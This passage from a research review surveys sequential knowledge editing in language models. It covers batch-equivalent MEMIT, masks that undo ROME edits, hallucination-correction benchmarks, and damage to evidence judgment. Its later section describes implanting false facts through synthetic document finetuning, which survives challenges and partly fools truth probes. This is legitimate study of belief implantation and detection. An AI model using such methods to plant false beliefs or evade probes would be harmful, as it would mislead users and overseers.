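Protecting past keys makes each new update smaller, but the updates still accumulate. The batch-equivalent method measures every gap from the original weights, so it does not add the same correction repeatedly.

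The example is deliberately extreme. If the edits all had one fixed target value, the gap in a real editor would shrink after each update, and growth would stop. The theorem also assumes that keys and gaps never exceed some fixed size. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both can grow with the weights as a model nears collapse, so for the first two kinds of editor the bounds may fail just when the damage is worst. Batch-equivalent editing is safer in this respect because it computes keys and gaps from the original model, which doesn't change.

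The experiments broadly follow the predicted order. On LLaMA-3 8B, editing methods that did not account for earlier edits failed within a few hundred edits, while those that protected the keys from earlier edits worked for thousands. MEMIT with this protection worked until around 6,000 edits, when the model's weights grew sharply and both its editing scores and its accuracy on a sentiment test dropped.

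RECT and PRUNE only modify updates that another editor has computed, so in this theory they have the same rate of growth as that editor. Liu and colleagues added each to a version of AlphaEdit that ignores past edits and found that each delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits.

That is hard to reconcile with the 78.86% efficacy that Xu and colleagues report for PRUNE after 4,000 edits. The two teams' results for AlphaEdit also differ. It scored 90.18% after 4,000 edits in one paper and failed after about 2,000 in the other, though both tests used CounterFact edits on an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3. Liu and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the model and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top choice. Differences like these might explain part of the gap. Nobody has run MOSE and batch-equivalent editing under the same conditions, so it is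 unclear which is better.

### Ten thousand edits to Qwen3-8B

Batch-equivalent editing needs few changes to MEMIT, whose batch formula multiplies RK₁ᵀ by the inverse of C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ. Both matrices are sums over edits, so each new fact adds one term to each. The editor then recomputes the update from these matrices and adds it to the original weights, without having to store the full list of past edits.

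Liu and colleagues applied 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B in this way, one at a time:

| Measure | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Generalization | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Locality | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.5% | 70.5% |
| Sentiment | 83.0% | 81.5% |

The model had not collapsed. All the general-ability scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per test, so the MMLU score fell by roughly four questions. But the tests do not include open-ended writing or multi-step problems, so they could miss subtler damage. Generalization was weaker, since even after 1,000 edits the model gave the new answer to only about half of the paraphrases. It did much better on zsRE, with 84.5% after 10,000 edits.

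The locality score of 8.8% is hard to interpret because the paper's tables give no score for unedited Qwen3-8B. It would mean that the edits had changed nine in ten unrelated answers only if the unedited model scored 100%. The best clue comes from LLaMA-3 8B, where SERAC and GRACE, two methods that leave the original weights alone, both scored 21.6%. SERAC's edits had all failed, so its score should be close to the unedited model's. Batch-equivalent AlphaEdit scored 20.8% on the same model after 10,000 edits, which suggests very little damage.

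These ceilings are probably low because the score requires the dataset's expected answer to be the model's most probable one, and an unedited model often gives a different wording or a wrong answer. Ma and colleagues' CounterFact locality score only requires the expected answer to be more probable than the edit's new answer, so the two kinds of score aren't comparable. For Qwen3-8B, it is safe to conclude only that locality fell by 2.5 points between 1,000 and 10,000 edits. How much the first 1,000 edits lowered it is unknown.

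Editing in sequence is exactly equivalent to batch editing in theory, but rounding errors can make the results differ in practice. The Qwen3-8B results come from recomputing the whole update at each step, and they matched those of batch editing to the decimal place. A faster version updates the previous result instead, and its efficacy after 10,000 edits was 81.2%. The faster version also produced the paper's main speed result, taking about 9 hours to make 10,000 edits to LLaMA-3 8B, compared with 15 to 28 hours for other methods.

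The guarantee also requires each layer to have its own independent editing targets. In standard MEMIT, a change to one layer alters the keys in the next, so the stored sums go out of date. Liu and colleagues still tested their method with standard MEMIT, computing each target value from the latest edited model. Efficacy on CounterFact was 93.8%, compared with 92.1% for a true batch edit, so losing the guarantee did not lower efficacy in that test.

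Facts that change more than once pose a different problem. If an editor records one new president and later another, both edits have nearly the same key, and a least-squares solution will fit a value somewhere between the two. The editor could subtract the first edit's terms from both sums before adding the second's, but only if someone had kept those terms and noticed the conflict. Different facts about one subject can also interfere with each other, because the key comes mainly from the subject's name. Liu and colleagues list such edits among the unsolved problems.

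## Evidence from other groups: what an edit changes inside the model and in use

Ma's papers mostly judge an edit by how the model completes short prompts, which leaves open what has happened to the old fact. Suppose a company moves its head office from Paris to London and someone edits a model to match. The edit has corrected the answer if the model answers "London" when asked where the office is. It has changed the belief if the model also uses the new location in other tasks, such as planning a visit to the head office. It has removed the old knowledge only if nobody can recover "Paris" from the weights. Removal is unnecessary for a company's move, but it is the goal when the fact is private or dangerous. An edit can achieve one of these results and fail at the others.

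### Is the old fact still in the weights?

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that many different edits depend on. They trained a single mask across 3,000 ROME edits. The mask is a grid of ones and zeros, the same size as the edited matrix, that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. Training favored masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one, removed few weights and kept the model's outputs close to the original's. They then applied the mask to 1,700 edits not used in training. They did the same for MEMIT, with 1,000 edits for training and 1,000 for testing.

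| Editor and model | Weights removed from one edited matrix | Unseen edits reversed | Original top answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The mask wasn't trained on the test facts, so it can't have supplied their old answers. It could have reversed some edits by favoring common answers, since the test edits used the same ten relations as the training edits. But on ten other relations, the ROME mask still reversed 77% of edits on GPT-2 XL and 59% on LLaMA-3.2. Most of the old facts must therefore have survived, which isn't very surprising, since ROME changes only one matrix.

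Holmov and colleagues go further and argue that edits work by "hijacking attention". In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's MLP pushed towards the new answer about 35 times as strongly as the unedited layer had pushed towards the old one. Later attention layers also contributed more, while later MLPs behaved much as before. The mask removed the attention spikes. The hijacking argument is less convincing, because ROME's inventors already thought that later attention layers read the value that the MLP writes. A very strong new value should therefore raise attention's contribution whether or not the edit hijacks attention, and removing the value at its source should lower it again.

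Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. ROME clearly depends on the masked weights, though more than a third of edits succeeded without them. A random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from disabling any tenth of the matrix that ROME edits. They did not test AlphaEdit, and they analysed attention in only two of the three models.

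If an edit overrides a fact instead of rewriting it in place, it shouldn't matter much whether the edited layer is the one that holds the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they used the noise-and-restore method from the ROME paper to measure how much information each layer carried. They then ran ROME at several layers and found that it did not succeed more often where the fact seemed to be. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between edit success and the information measured there was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the fact's measured location raised this to 94.8%.

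Part of this is a ceiling effect, since ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. However, they also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact by lowering the true answer's probability. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and the fact's location never explained more than a further 3.2 points. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. So a fact's location is a poor guide to where to edit it, even when the goal is to erase it.

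### Correcting answers in use

An edit meant to correct an answer may not need to remove the old fact, as long as the model reliably gives the new one. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual test sets can't show whether it does, because they don't check that the model was wrong before the edit. CounterFact avoids this problem by using false facts as its edits, but people usually want to replace a falsehood with a truth.

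*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* introduces HalluEditBench, a benchmark of more than 6,000 false answers that models actually gave, across 9 domains and 26 topics. MEMIT and one form of fine-tuning, which score close to 100% on an older dataset, did much worse at correcting these errors. In-context editing and GRACE, which leave the original weights unchanged, corrected the most. According to the paper's project page, every method except in-context editing barely improved the answers to differently worded questions, or made them worse. Models edited by those methods also did worse than unedited ones on questions that needed the corrected fact as one step in a chain of reasoning.

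The scoring method can also hide failed edits. Many tests use teacher forcing, which feeds the model the desired answer piece by piece and checks each next prediction. In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this with free writing in Vision-R1, a model that reasons in text about an image before answering. Edits scored close to 100% under teacher forcing. In free writing, the model's output often described the picture, mentioned that it contradicted the edit and gave the old answer. With in-context editing and a different photo of the subject, edits succeeded 57.2% of the time if the photo was compatible with the new fact and 10.8% if it wasn't. Relying on a photo over a false edit is arguably what users would want, but a teacher-forcing score near 100% doesn't reveal this behavior. The tests did not include ROME or MEMIT.

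### Judging retrieved documents after a thousand edits

A deployed model often has to weigh its memory against documents from a search. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, asked whether editing affects how a model does this for facts that nobody has edited. Suppose the model remembers answer A and a document gives answer B. Anand measured

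M = log P(B | question, document) − log P(A | question, document)

If the model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.02, M is about −2.3, so the model favors the answer from its memory. Anand took 174 facts that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reliably recalled and wrote four documents for each. One supported the model's answer, one reported a genuine update, one made a plain false claim, and one made that claim with an unsupported appeal to authority. Anand then compared M before and after 1,000 edits to other facts, keeping the question, document and both answers the same.

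The average of M was misleading because increases for some facts cancelled decreases for others. The spread of M changed more consistently. It narrowed after editing, which suggests that the model was distinguishing less between cases.

A smaller spread isn't necessarily harmful, so Anand also ranked the model's decisions by confidence, measured as the size of the margin between A and B. If a system may decline to answer, its errors should fall among its least confident decisions. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) measures this by tracking the error rate as the system answers more of the questions, and lower is better. Halving every margin wouldn't change the ranking, so it wouldn't change the AURC.

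| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 1,000 edits | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread, relative to unedited | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.75% | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random noise of matched size | 62.50% | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 62.75% | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 30.70 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model's MMLU score is close to the 25% that guessing would give, so AlphaEdit's AURC reflects a badly damaged model, even though its edits had a 100% success rate.

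The noise control shows that the size of the weight change alone doesn't explain the harm. Anand also increased the noise in five steps. The strongest level cut the MMLU score to 37.25% but raised AURC by only 0.088. MEMIT raised AURC by more, even though its MMLU score was still 60.50%.

MEMIT seems to be better evidence than cautious LoRA, which Anand treats as the cleanest case because its MMLU score matched the unedited model's to four decimal places. All the MMLU scores are multiples of a quarter of a point, which suggests a test of 400 questions, so the match means 251 correct answers both times and is partly luck. LoRA also tripled perplexity, and noise that raised perplexity almost as much (to 25.97) did about four-fifths as much harm. MEMIT did nearly as much harm as LoRA while raising perplexity by less than 2 and lowering the MMLU score by about nine questions.

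Anand then tested the models with a real retriever. For every question it returned only a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one, so this was a stress test. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4% after MEMIT and to 47.1% after cautious LoRA. The size of the effect is still uncertain, because on a second model, Mistral-7B, LoRA raised AURC by between 0.047 and 0.149 depending only on the order of the edits. M also did not predict which individual facts a MEMIT-edited model would get wrong.

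### What else should change when a fact changes?

Testing whether an edit has changed a model's belief requires deciding what should follow from the new fact. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard this can be. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both something else, and the edit doesn't settle which. Learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change how likely it is to be venomous, but it's hard to say by how much. If the moon were made of cheese, nobody knows what the Apollo missions would have brought back. What follows also depends on what the model already believes, and editors supply only a sentence, with no source or evidence to weigh against those beliefs.

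Philosophers have studied such questions for decades as problems of belief revision. Hase and colleagues use the Bayesian standard, which requires a reasoner to update the probability of every related claim in proportion to the evidence. To know the exact right answers, they trained a language model from scratch on artificial sentences based on Wikidata and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. After an edit, the language model's probabilities for related facts consistently diverged from the Bayesian ones. Vague standards therefore can't fully explain the failure to update related facts, because it also occurs when the right update is known.

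They also question whether language models have beliefs to edit. A model might imitate many speakers who disagree, in which case it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. Even if a model has learned some way of revising its beliefs, there is no obvious reason a little training on one sentence should trigger it.

### Tests of belief depth

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) avoid some of these problems by specifying the consequences in advance. For each of 24 false facts, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They say a model "believes" a fact if it uses the fact in related tasks, sticks to it when challenged and represents it internally much as it represents true statements.

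They compared three ways of implanting the facts in Llama 3.3 70B: AlphaEdit, a system prompt, and synthetic document finetuning (SDF). The system prompt was the best of 20 that Claude had written to be as convincing as possible. SDF trains the model on 40,000 generated articles, papers and textbook passages consistent with the fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Models given the false fact through a system prompt or SDF generally gave answers that fitted it. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not, and their answers often reflected one aspect of the story without the rest.

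The prompted models then tended to give up the fact under pressure. SDF models mostly kept it, both when told that someone had trained them on something false and during a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, also made little difference in tests on Qwen3-32B. SDF was weakest on the most absurd facts. One model used inverse-cube gravity to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text.

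AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage here because its inventors designed it for short facts. Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into single sentences with a subject and an object. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short enough to edit but doesn't identify the amendment, and adding that detail contaminates the key that AlphaEdit uses to store the fact. The results are good evidence that AlphaEdit can't implant a complicated story, but weaker evidence about simple facts such as a new head office.

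Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal state to predict whether a statement is true. After SDF, probes trained on general knowledge usually classified the implanted fact as true and the original as false. They did the same after prompting, even though prompted models stopped asserting the fact when challenged, so passing this test isn't enough to show that a model believes the fact. Stricter probes, trained on a smaller model containing both true and false implanted facts, detected most of the falsehoods, missing only some of the most plausible ones implanted by SDF.

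SDF also has drawbacks. It uses about 20 million tokens of generated text per fact, and the basic version makes a model bring up the fact in conversations where it doesn't belong. Mixing in web pages and marking the synthetic documents with a special prefix reduced this but did not eliminate it. Evidence on how far the method generalizes is mixed. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis shifted a model's sentiment on direct questions but not its behavior on downstream tasks. Those topics are closer to political attitudes than to facts like an oven temperature, which may be why the results differ.

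### Can better methods remove these limits?

One view is that the failures come from particular training targets and update rules, and that better ones will remove them. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) make the best case for this in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*. They noticed that editing researchers usually fine-tune a model on one fact until the model has learned it, then move on to the next without returning to it. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set of examples several times. Switching to this approach, with no other change, raised one fine-tuning method's success from 75.3% to 99.7% for 1,000 edits on LLaMA-3 8B, and its success on paraphrases from 67.2% to 91.8%.

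Computing each update from several facts at once then reduced the damage to general abilities. Yang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the same model in 160 different places, and it could learn the new facts in nearly all of them. This fits the earlier finding that where a fact is stored is a poor guide to where to edit it.

Their final method, LocFT-BF, made 100,000 edits to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, and its average score on general tasks fell only from 64.84% to 62.54%. AlphaEdit collapsed on the 7-billion-parameter version after 3,000 edits, much as it did in Anand's test. When new facts arrive over time, LocFT-BF trains the model again on all the edits so far, which is similar to batch-equivalent editing.

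Anand's LoRA results don't count against this method, because Anand trained on one edit at a time, which Yang and colleagues criticize. But Yang's group did not report locality or test what follows from an edited fact, and success on paraphrases was only 57.6% after the 100,000 edits.

In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) use an external memory instead. Their method stores new facts as text, adds the relevant ones to the prompt and lowers the probability of the old answer's first token. On RIPE, a benchmark of an edit's effects on related facts, it scored 96.3% for generalization and 99.8% for locality, compared with 48.2% and 28.6% for AlphaEdit.

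The opposing view is that locate-then-edit methods can only suppress an answer. In its strongest form, the claim is that the editor strengthens one route from a subject to a new object, while the rest of the model's knowledge stays organized around the old one. That would explain why reversed questions still get the old answer, why edited models can't reason from the new fact, and why a mask can bring the old answer back. It would also explain why editing works in layers that don't seem to hold the fact. In the one direct test of whether more effort helps, Slocum and colleagues gave AlphaEdit many more rewordings of each claim and saw no consistent gain.

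"Can only" is still stronger than the evidence. The masking experiments covered only two editors, and a model can reason with the new fact even if the old one remains in place. Another experiment by Slocum and colleagues suggests that the training signal matters more than the form of the weight change. They restricted SDF to rank-one updates, the form ROME uses, and after ten passes over the documents it still implanted beliefs well. The comparison isn't exact, because LoRA usually changes many matrices while ROME changes one. A closer test would train a single matrix on varied documents and then ask the model to reason from the fact.

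The case for better methods is strong for correcting answers, has some support from SDF for changing beliefs, and is much weaker for removing facts. Jung and colleagues leave the old fact in the weights by design, and Yang and colleagues did not test whether their method erases it. A probe that classifies the original fact as false after SDF doesn't show that the fact is gone, since a model can represent a statement as false and still contain it. Suppression and removal would both produce a low probability for the old answer. To tell them apart, someone with access to the weights has to try to recover the fact, and a failed attempt shows only that the methods they tried didn't recover it.
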